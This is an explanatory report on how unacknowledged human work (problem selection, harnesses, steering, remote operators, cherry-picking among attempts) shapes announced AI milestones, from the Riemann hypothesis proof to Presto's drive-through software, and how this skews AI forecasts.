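# Hidden human contributions to AI milestones and their effect on forecasts

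## AI milestones and the human steps behind them

An AI milestone is a publicly announced result that people treat as evidence of a new level of AI capability. People usually help produce such results, but news reports often mention only the machine. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Straits Times ran the news as *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026). The Associated Press ran it as *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), with AI as the helper.

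Alpöge credits both himself and Claude in his statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two lines of thought from a simplified "toy" problem and "guided us to the right situation" for the full one, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and the Lean community has confirmed that it is correct. Two days after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, complained that many people on social media thought AI alone had done it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) adds that current AI could not have managed without such a guide. A successful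 collaboration cannot establish this, and testing it would require an unaided run in which no person intervenes between the first prompt and the final output.

A hidden human contribution is human work that affected a result but that the people announcing the result omitted or played down. The amount of such work varies widely. In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic had Claude write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and the model worked largely by itself for eleven days. Anthropic says people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

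AI forecasters try to put probabilities and dates on what AI systems will be able to do, using test scores, expert surveys, and sites and markets where people predict or bet on dated questions. Milestones affect all of these sources because they are the most visible data points and often the events that settle a question. A week before Alpöge's announcement, users of Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved around 2035. In July their forecast was in the 2040s, though Mowshowitz warns that many of them rarely update their entries. Within days of the news, the odds on a betting market that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous open problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. How Alpöge and Claude divided the work hardly matters for that bet, because a solution by a mathematician with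 a model would count as much as one by a model alone, but it matters a great deal for forecasting when AI will do research without mathematicians.

### Where people enter

In a hypothetical case, a company announces that its model has proved a thirty-year-old conjecture about graphs, which are networks of dots and lines.

The human work begins before anyone runs the model. A mathematician on the company's staff reads through forty open conjectures and picks twelve that the model might be able to solve. People still almost always choose the problem. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) classifies 24 recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, and in every one a person had formulated or selected the question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) says that people also generally define the problem,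 pick the training data and set the measure of success for predictive systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

A team that chooses its own problems can favour ones that happen to suit machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that nobody can suspect the Riemann hypothesis was chosen this way, because people had named it as a warning sign over three decades. He is right about the choice of problem, but Alpöge played a large part in choosing the approach to it.

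The mathematician next restates the conjecture as a claim about matrices, because the model handles algebra better than pictures. A good restatement can remove much of the difficulty, but it doesn't appear in a log that begins with the prompt. Tian and Narayanan note that even a single direct prompt may follow substantial human work to make the question precise.

Two engineers then spend three weeks on the harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, checks and repeated attempts. Their harness lets the model run programs, store half-finished lemmas and send each draft to a second copy of itself for criticism. As Tian and Narayanan observe, a harness shifts the researchers' effort into designing the search and its tests. A run with no human messages can therefore still depend on weeks of human design. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem used a harness that grew out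 of Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. But a team can often reuse a harness on the next problem with little extra work.

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and computing power to draw out what a model can do. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, Google gave its model more thinking time, a set of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints, according to the company's description in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had struggled with for more than half a century. The celebrated part of the prompt was an instruction not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. But the page-long prompt also gave the model mathematical information,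 in the form of a list of techniques that had already failed.

Steering means the hints, corrections or changes of direction that people give a system while it is working. For example, on the fourth day of a run, a mathematician might see the model retrying a hopeless induction and tell it to try a probabilistic argument. That hint may decide the outcome, or it may make no difference because the model was about to try that approach anyway. The log records the hint but not what the model would have done without it.

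The model settles one of the twelve conjectures, and the company does not mention the other eleven. This is human selection, where a person chooses which problems, attempts or outputs the public sees.

Repair is the correction or editing of a model's work before publication, as when a mathematician spends an afternoon closing a gap in one lemma of a successful draft. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, lists repair with problem selection, verification and exposition as the human work that lets a model's proof search yield serious results. Outsiders often cannot measure how much repair was done. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The experts who checked the proof saw only an edited version of the model's train of thought, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI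 announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

The next step is verification. An automatic verifier is a program that accepts or rejects outputs without human judgement, and in mathematics the usual one is Lean. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told Golden that the computer is "way pickier than I am". Experts still have to check that the theorem in the code matches the one in the announcement, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. In the invented case, the mathematician writes the Lean statement by hand for this reason. A Lean certificate establishes that the proof is correct, but it doesn't record who found the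 proof or how much help they had.

Finally the press office writes the headline: "AI model proves thirty-year-old conjecture".

### Concealed, dropped and inherited help

Sometimes people conceal the human help outright. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay from a year of research inside a robotics laboratory, describes a speaker who asked his humanoid robot for a hug in front of an audience. The robot embraced him, but an operator with a headset and a remote was controlling its every movement from just out of view, so the audience could not have corrected for the operator's role when judging the robot.

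In other cases the researchers disclose the human help, but headlines leave it out. Alpöge described his part in the Riemann proof on the day, yet Forshaw's (2026) article about it was titled *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The article's summary line does mention an employee who claimed to have solved the problem using an AI tool, and a careful reader can correct this kind of omission in a minute. Good disclosure can also be short. In August 2026 a paper on the Riemann zeta function appeared with Claude (2026) as its named author. A note on the first page credits the argument and its verification to Claude, names the person who posed the problem and guided the investigation, and names two more who studied the result and take responsibility for communicating it.

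Many disclosures give less detail. For 11 of the 24 results they examined, Tian and Narayanan could not tell from the public record whether the researchers had used a short prompt, a long dialogue or a harness.

Every result also draws on training data and earlier literature. Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that mathematical AI is trained on the output of centuries in which mathematicians built and rebuilt their theories. Alpöge calls his and Claude's argument a descendant of one by Stepanov, who worked on a related problem. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and nobody thinks less of their results for it. A forecaster can ask whether each kind of help will be available next time. The literature and the harness will be, but a mathematician of Alpöge's ability may not be. Help from earlier work is misleading mainly when the literature already contained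 most or all of the answer.

People can also conceal AI's contributions. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* warns that researchers who expect less credit for AI-assisted work, especially those applying for early-career jobs, may keep quiet about the assistance. Tao says the community should avoid such covert use "at all costs". Where it happens, the public record understates what AI can do.

### Capability, reliability and autonomy

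Capability is what a system can do at all. Reliability is how often it succeeds, and autonomy is how little help it needs.

The invented proof is evidence of the combined capability of a model, a harness and one mathematician. On reliability, the company's record is one conjecture in twelve. The announcement is almost no evidence of autonomy, because of the hint on the fourth day and the mended lemma. Readers of the headline will still tend to credit the model with capability, reliability and autonomy, probably because the three go together in people. A mathematician who has proved one hard theorem can usually prove others, and usually did not have a colleague correcting her course. The headline "AI model proves conjecture" is also worded like a sentence about a person working alone, and it leaves out the mathematician who helped.

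Real results can also show one of the three without the others. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded that the models had become more reliable on easy and medium problems but had shown no new capability, although many people had taken the result as a new level of ability. It compared the six problems on a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team. Five scored 25 or less, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The models failed the sixth, which scored 50, a level Chen had given to only two other problems in that time. The work on Fermat's Last Theorem is strong evidence of autonomy on a very long task, but weaker evidence of an ability to discover, because mathematicians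 have known a proof since the 1990s.

Autonomy comes in degrees, and researchers have proposed several scales for it, among them the five levels in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026).

### Tao's template

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguishes such claims by writing the general claim about AI and mathematics as a template: in the near future, some AI tools, at some cost and under some amount of human supervision, will manage some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and to some standard of correctness and quality. Each way of filling in the "somes" gives a different conjecture, which may be weak or very strong. Two people who argue over whether "AI can do research mathematics" may have filled them in differently and agree on the facts.

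For the invented proof, the blanks look like this:

| Blank | Filled from the headline | Filled from the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | An AI model | The model inside a harness that took two engineers three weeks |
| Cost | Nothing | Computing bill, plus the staff's time |
| Supervision | Nothing | Restated problem, page-long prompt, one change of method |
| Task | Proving an open conjecture | Proving a conjecture that a mathematician had picked as promising |
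| Field | Nothing | Graphs, restated as matrices |
| Success rate | Nothing | One of twelve |
| Quality | "Proves" | Correct in Lean, after a person mended one lemma |

The supervision blank is the hardest to fill with a number. Tian and Narayanan recommend describing who did what at each stage rather than stating what percentage of a result is human, because hours worked, length of text, number of proof steps and originality would all give different figures. The human and model contributions also depend on each other. For example, a person's reduction may make the model's lemma possible, and the person may then need that lemma to complete the rest of the proof.

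Tao complains that most public evidence about AI and mathematics comes from outside controlled conditions. Developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the human scaffolding, the computing used and the overlap with earlier literature. He cites First Proof, which supplies most of this missing information, as an exception. Working mathematicians contribute research problems to the project whose solutions they know but have never posted online. In the second batch, four AI systems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026, attempted ten problems, and expert referees graded the answers. Seven problems received at least one passing solution, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. That total combines all four systems, so any single system may have solved fewer.

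## People doing the work credited to the machine

Substitution occurs when a person performs, live or behind the scenes, a step that the audience believes the machine performed. For example, when a humanoid robot hugged a speaker on stage, a human operator did all the work that the audience was judging. Labeling training data in advance is not substitution, because the machine still performs the step itself. Substitution can also cover only part of a task, as when software turns a customer's speech into text and a person types the order into the till.

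The most famous example is the Turk, a chess-playing automaton that the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in 1770. A chess master hidden in the cabinet moved the pieces with levers and magnets. The Turk beat most of its opponents, including Napoleon, during 84 years of exhibitions. Many spectators suspected a trick, but nobody published a full explanation until 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the machine. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a true chess machine would always win, so the Turk's occasional losses showed that a person was controlling it. His conclusion was right but his reasoning was wrong, since the first real chess programs often lost.

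### Phone calls, shops and demonstrations

In 2018 Google presented Duplex, a system that phones restaurants and books tables in a convincingly human voice. A year later Google confirmed to the New York Times that call-centre workers started about 25% of the calls and that 15% needed human intervention, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019). Gizmodo Australia took the 15% as a share of the calls the AI started, which would leave about 64% of all calls fully automated. If Google meant 15% of all calls, 60% were fully automated.

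The newspaper's reporters used Duplex to call more than a dozen restaurants, and people made three of the four successful bookings. That share is higher than Google's numbers suggest, but four bookings are too few to contradict them. If people took part in 40% of calls, they would be involved in at least three out of four bookings about 18% of the time. Android Authority (2019) reports that, as a precaution, the software passed a request to a person when something about it seemed suspicious. In other cases, people took over calls that had gone wrong.

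The human share is harder to establish for Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, where cameras and sensors record what customers pick up so that they can leave without passing a till. In May 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that more than 1,000 people in India had worked on the system in mid-2022. Their jobs included labelling video to train it and double-checking some purchases. The report drew little attention until it spread online nearly a year later, as its reporter recounts in The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*. Retail Insight Network quotes the reporter as saying that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022, against an internal target of 20 to 50.

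Amazon disputed the number of staff, and in April 2024 it denied that the shops relied on reviewers "watching from afar". It acknowledged that staff labelled footage to improve the software and validated some transactions, but said they did not watch live video to produce receipts. It gave no review rate of its own.

Both accounts can be true, because a reviewer who checks a recording after the customer has left is not watching live. The reported rate does not mean that people worked out 70% of the bills, since one sale could prompt several reviews and a reviewer might only confirm the software's answer. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, however, describes the reviews as covering cases where the system had failed. In those cases, a person substituted for the software by supplying what it could not. Knowing how often reviewers changed a bill would settle the matter, but nobody has published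 that figure.

People can also do the machine's work while preparing a demonstration. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a pair of hands and talk about what they were doing. Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, then edited the results. In the video Gemini seems to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors unaided, but the prompt included a hint that it was a game. Google disclosed in the caption that it had cut delays and shortened answers, and it published the prompts in a post for developers. Someone who saw only the video would still have credited the model with finding the important moments in the footage, although people had chosen them.

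At an event in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests. The robots walked by themselves, but people remotely controlled much of the rest, including conversation. Some guests learned this by asking the robots. Tesla did not say how much of the robots' behavior people controlled. A researcher writing in Just Tech saw a similar arrangement at a robot race, where four engineers worked around one humanoid. Two supported a frame in case the robot fell, and two steered with a keyboard and a remote. The crowd applauded at the finish line, and only the robot appeared on camera.

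Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026, was meant to let only AI agents post while humans watched. Posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or plan private channels drew attention as signs that machines were organising themselves. But the site had no reliable way to stop a person from posting as an agent. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people. One person can run many real agents, so these figures do not show what share of the posts people wrote, which remains unknown.

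### The Presto and Nate cases

The most exact figures come from a case against Presto Automation, which sold voice software for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five registration statements that its product eliminated human order taking. Its own version of the product worked in three steps:

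1. Software turned the customer's speech into text.
2. A worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.
3. Software converted the confirmation into audio for the customer.

Workers initially entered every order taken through Presto's system. In June 2023 the company began testing a version that could complete some orders alone, but people still entered about 70% of orders.

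Presto had also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in by a worker in the Philippines could still count as "non-intervention". Presto disclosed in December 2023 that, even by this measure, the average across restaurants using its own technology was 85%. In January of that year, an executive had complained internally that Presto was advertising its accuracy without revealing that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Even an analyst who covered the company's shares thought the rate counted only orders handled without any human involvement, until Presto disclosed more that November, after learning of the SEC's investigation.

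The SEC also objected that, until September 2022, every unit Presto had installed ran on another company's technology, which Presto called its own. This matters more to Presto's investors than to people forecasting AI, because the technology was software regardless of which company made it. However, Presto's executives knew that the supplier also used human agents to some extent.

The SEC found that Presto had violated section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which forbids obtaining money in a sale of securities through false or misleading statements of important facts. Negligence is enough to violate this section, so the SEC did not have to prove intent to deceive. It also found violations of section 13(a) of the Securities Exchange Act and related rules, which require accurate reports and internal procedures to keep them accurate. Presto accepted an order to stop violating these provisions,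 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on the legal liability of company directors.

Three months later, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, whose app promised to complete purchases on any shopping site with a single tap. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger told investors the app worked without people except in certain "edge cases", when its real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed the rate. They say Nate's engineers built bots for some purchases in late 2021, but these were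 the kind of simple automation that Saniger had told investors the company didn't use.

Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC filed a parallel civil case, and the two actions concern more than $42 million in investment, according to The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing-Related Securities Fraud* (2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

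Both cases concern what the companies told investors. Securities law does not prohibit a company from using people to do work behind an AI product. A laboratory that announces a result without using it to sell securities mostly decides for itself how much human help to disclose.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars are harder to classify under the definition, because people help them during real journeys but the operators insist that these people are not driving. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and they described broadly similar arrangements. When the car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote worker, who can answer a question or suggest a path. The software then decides whether to follow the advice.

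Aurora runs driverless trucks that can request help from its staff, who cannot steer, brake or accelerate them. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might need help. If nobody answers a request, the truck is supposed to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway. At Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, agents do tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. Waymo wrote in its reply to Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

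The operators argue that someone who suggests a path is not performing the "dynamic driving task", an engineering term for the moment-to-moment work of controlling a vehicle and responding to the road. Waymo also argues that delays matter less for advice than for remote driving. A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Such delays would seriously handicap a person trying to brake remotely for a pedestrian.

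According to Tesla's reply, its remote staff may change a car's path and, as a last resort, take direct control at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo's staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company says it has never used this tool outside training.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called the figures a trade secret. May Mobility, a smaller operator, argued that they could mislead because companies have no standard way of measuring them. That is a fair objection to comparing companies, but one company's figures over time would still be informative.

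Waymo's staffing limits how much help its agents can give. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. If all 70 worked without a pause, they would have less than two minutes per ride, including the time they spend on collisions and calls with the police. That is too little time for them to be secretly driving the fleet. The cars could still depend on them, since a car might need only ten seconds of advice to finish a trip it could not have finished alone.

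Bad advice from a person can also determine what the car does. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker, which its software could have rejected.

Under the definition, ordinary remote assistance counts as substitution for only one step of driving, deciding what to do in a confusing situation, and only when a person decides and the audience believes the car did. Waymo published a description of the practice in 2024, so an informed reader would not be fooled, though Markey's office considers it largely unknown to the public. Tesla's low-speed takeovers count as substitution for driving itself, over a short distance, if the passenger doesn't know about them.

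### What forecasters would have got wrong

A spectator who believed in 1770 that the Turk played chess by itself would have dated strong machine chess more than two centuries too early. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that did play by itself, but it could play only a simple endgame, and no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

The error over Duplex was much smaller. Anyone who thought in 2019 that the calls were fully automated was overestimating the system, but during the pandemic Google reported in *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* that 99% of calls were. By then Duplex was also phoning businesses to check their opening hours, which is probably easier than booking a table, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. Even so, someone who had dismissed Duplex as a disguised call centre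 would soon have been more wrong than someone who believed it was fully automated. The Gemini video was also only a year or two early. In 2025 Google began letting phone users talk with Gemini about what their camera was showing.

If the allegations are true, Nate's investors had no evidence that software could shop across the web. That ability came later, when OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. Operator could use a web browser and fill in order forms, but it handed control back to the user for payment details.

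Amazon withdrew Just Walk Out from its large grocery shops in 2024, although a forecaster might have expected the system's cameras to replace supermarket tills quickly. In January 2026, the company announced that it would close its Go and Fresh shops. More than 360 locations belonging to other companies still use the system. Retail Insight Network attributes the 2024 withdrawal to labelling work that grew too heavy without improving the model enough, while Amazon says that customers on a big weekly shop wanted to see a running total. Only the labelling explanation would be a reason to expect slower progress in AI. Without a current review rate, nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the work is automated in the remaining shops.

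Presto's investors would have believed that software was taking more than 95% of orders when it was completing none by itself. The later figure of 70% human entry may understate what the software could do, because people may step in where they aren't needed. Presto's new chief executive, quoted in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, thought agents intervened too often and kept the AI from learning from unusual orders. The company began a trial without them and warned restaurants to expect worse service at first. Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, reports that the company sold its assets to an investor group in December 2024 and continued as Presto Phoenix. Neither the trial nor the sale shows that the software can now work without people.

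For Optimus, the size of the error depends on the skill. AI could already hold a spoken conversation in October 2024, so crediting the robots with that would have done little damage to a forecast. But the event was no evidence that robots could handle glasses in a crowd on their own. Tesla has since released videos of Optimus doing household chores autonomously, though viewers can't tell from a video how many attempts came before it. On Moltbook, language models could already write posts like the ones that caused the stir. The mistake was to treat the posts as evidence that agents had come up with the ideas unprompted.

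Forecasters are likely to misread "fully autonomous" cars as needing no staff, and so to overlook the cost of keeping people on call as a service spreads. The work seems to be shrinking. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially as its software has improved. It tracks them by city and time of day but has not published the numbers.

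## Choosing the best result from many attempts

Even when a system produces a result without human help, people can shape what the public learns about it by choosing which results to publish. They can select among problems, attempts or outputs. A laboratory selects among problems when it tries a model on five hundred conjectures and announces only the ten the model solved. It selects among attempts when it runs the model on one conjecture many times and reports only the run that worked. It selects among outputs when every run produces something presentable, such as a story or a picture, and a person publishes the best one.

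Readers usually don't see all the problems or runs that were tried, including the failures, so they can't calculate the success rate. A model reported to have solved ten problems might have solved everything it tried or failed 98% of the time.

### How repetition makes a rare success likely

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

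1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system succeeds in 2% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With 35 attempts, the chance is already slightly above 50%. A company that ran the system 100 times would probably have a success to announce, even though the system fails 49 times out of 50.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because the same model with the same prompt tends to make the same mistakes. This makes repetition less useful for a given average success rate. For example, a 2% success rate could be an average over many conjectures, where the model has no chance on half of them and a 4% chance per attempt on the rest. A hundred attempts at a randomly chosen conjecture would then produce at least one success about 49% of the time, compared with 87% if the attempts were independent. In the extreme case, the model always solves 2% of conjectures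 and never solves the others, so the chance stays at 2% however many attempts it makes.

Developers try to make the attempts less correlated by varying the prompts or having copies of a model try different approaches, but this only partly works. Bolzano, a system built mostly at Charles University in Prague, runs several copies of a model in parallel on the same problem. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bolzano* that these copies share a starting point and may not produce independent approaches or errors.

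Even when the number of attempts is known, the underlying success rate may be very uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved one research problem in one of 11 runs, according to the website Garry's List, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki found the solution very impressive. One success in 11 suggests a rate of about 9%, but it is also compatible with a rate below 1% or above 30%. The successful run is good evidence that the model could solve the problem, but 11 runs are too few to estimate reliably how often it would.

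### Whether a program or an expert picks the winner

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a proof in Lean, and Lean rejects 98 of them. Nobody has to read the failures, so the selection counts as the system's own work, and anyone with the same model and budget could repeat it. A low success rate then just makes each proof more expensive. At 2%, a success takes 50 attempts on average, so if an attempt costs $10, a proof costs about $500. The company can fairly say that its system proves such theorems if it includes the failed attempts in the price.

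Now suppose the model writes its 100 proofs in ordinary prose and a mathematician reads them until she finds a correct one. She has supplied an ability the system lacked, which is telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. Without her, a customer who picked one of the 100 at random would have a 2% chance of getting a correct proof. Her judgement is part of the result, even if she wrote no mathematics and gave the model no hints.

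Many systems use another language model as the judge, which falls between these cases. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. From 1,000 proofs, of which 20 are correct, it will accept 18 correct proofs and 98 wrong ones. An expert then has 116 proofs to read instead of 1,000, but 84% of them are wrong, so the expert still has to make the final choice.

Lean doesn't remove people completely either. They still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem and that the result is new. A proof checker cannot establish novelty, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*. But people need to do these checks only for the proofs that pass, which is far less work than reading every attempt.

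### Stories and scientific papers

When OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, no program could judge whether a story was any good. GPT-2 continued whatever text a person gave it, and its best-known sample was a news report about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI labelled this sample "10 tries". An essay against recycling took 25, while some samples were first attempts. OpenAI also admitted to "meta-cherry-picking", meaning that its staff had chosen which samples to display. It estimated that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics.

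This was good disclosure for the time, and the unicorn story was real evidence of what GPT-2 could do. But a reader who missed the label would have overestimated how reliably it could do it. If GPT-2 could write a story that good only one time in ten, ten tries would still produce at least one about 65% of the time. The error soon shrank. In 2020 OpenAI tested whether readers could tell short news articles written by GPT-3, the next version, from human ones. Software selected the articles to prevent cherry-picking, and readers were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

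Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used people's judgement in a similar way in 2025. Its system, the AI Scientist, proposed hypotheses, ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers on the results. Sakana announced that one of these papers had passed peer review. The company's researchers had first chosen the three papers they considered best from a larger batch, taking variety as well as quality into account. They submitted these to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers had agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some submissions might be machine-written.

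One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew that paper before publication, as agreed with the organisers, and posted all three online with its own reviews. *Nature* published the team's account of the system in 2026.

The workshop's reviewers were therefore the second group of experts to judge the papers. The AI Scientist's own success rate should be calculated over the whole batch, since one in three is the success rate of the system and Sakana's researchers together. Sakana noted that workshops accept perhaps 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conference, and that it considered none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. The experiment showed that a machine could write a paper that unsuspecting specialists would accept at a workshop, which many people in 2025 would have doubted, but it was weak evidence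 that a laboratory could leave the system running and publish whatever it produced.

### Searching through Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists in a public database. They suit large experiments because a team can attempt every problem labelled "open" instead of choosing among them. Google researchers did roughly this in a study that Tony Feng and colleagues published in January 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran a system based on Google's Gemini model on 700 problems, and the study's headline figure is that the system addressed 13 of them.

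A language-model judge reduced the system's output on 700 problems to 212 candidate solutions. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask. The others exploited loose wording or a faulty statement, which made the problem trivial. Of the 13, five appeared to be new solutions, and the other eight already had solutions in older papers. The 13 amount to 1.9% of the 700 problems, but that figure is not the system's success rate at proving open conjectures, because it depends on this filtering and includes the eight problems with existing solutions.

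The same experiment therefore yields several success rates. The system gave a technically correct answer to at least 9% of the problems as written, a meaningful answer to 1.9%, and an apparently new solution to 0.7%. These are minimums, since people did not check the outputs that the language-model judge had rejected. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult, so the 0.7% rate does not apply to conjectures that many mathematicians have tried and failed to prove.

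Google DeepMind also tried a formal search, in which a model writes proofs in Lean and uses the checker's feedback to improve them. The search resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős statements, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Because Lean checked which proofs were valid, no human had to sift through hundreds of plausible failures. If the failed searches cost as much as the successful ones, each success cost roughly $10,000, which is modest compared with the cost of a year of a researcher's time. The difference between this 2.5% and the other study's 0.7% does not measure progress, because the two studies used different problem sets and methods.

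### Bolzano's 3,800 attempts

Zámečník and colleagues went further and stopped having people choose individual problems. They had first used Bolzano on problems that experts had selected, which led to eight results. For later experiments, language models extracted open questions from four collections of papers, checked whether anyone had already answered them, and wrote out each question with its definitions. Bolzano then worked on about 3,800 problems without human guidance on any of them.

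Each run lasted two or four rounds. In every round, one copy of the model attempted the problem, another criticised the attempt and updated a shared set of notes, and a third wrote a summary. The critic was a language model, not a proof checker, so an incorrect lemma could enter the notes and seem more credible as later copies repeated it. Sharing errors this way also makes attempts correlated. After the runs, software flagged promising outputs for people to assess.

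| Source of the problems | Problems | Promising | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New papers in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | 90 | 5.6% |
| Papers at STOC 2026, a theory conference | 420 | 41 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Older papers from theory conferences | 900 | 57 | 40 | 4.4% |
| Papers linked to a combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | 80 | 9.1% |
| Total | 3,800 | 485 | 214 | 5.6% |

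The STOC row has the lowest success rate but the most reliable count. It includes only the four solutions that the team checked carefully and the source papers' authors confirmed, although those authors reviewed only the main idea of two. In the other rows, "solved" is an estimate based partly on language models' assessments. Zámečník and colleagues say that feedback from many source papers' authors suggests the estimates are reasonable. So 1% is a minimum for the STOC problems, since the count excludes another 37 promising outputs, and 5.6% is a reasonable guess for the whole set.

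A person had to review 485 outputs closely instead of 3,800, and somewhat less than half of the 485 held up. The failures included missing assumptions, answers to a weaker question and rediscoveries of known results. A mathematician using Bolzano would need to be able to spot these failures or know someone who could.

### OpenAI's announcements before October 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems in fields such as geometry, coding theory and group theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes them as "a selection of ten results". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI had said each solution cost less than $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

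In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the team had tried other major problems without success. A pseudonymous mathematics poster, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that the team had attempted about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. A rumoured figure shouldn't be used in a forecast, but it shows why forecasters needed to know the number of attempts, since ten successes from 20 problems would have implied a very different model.

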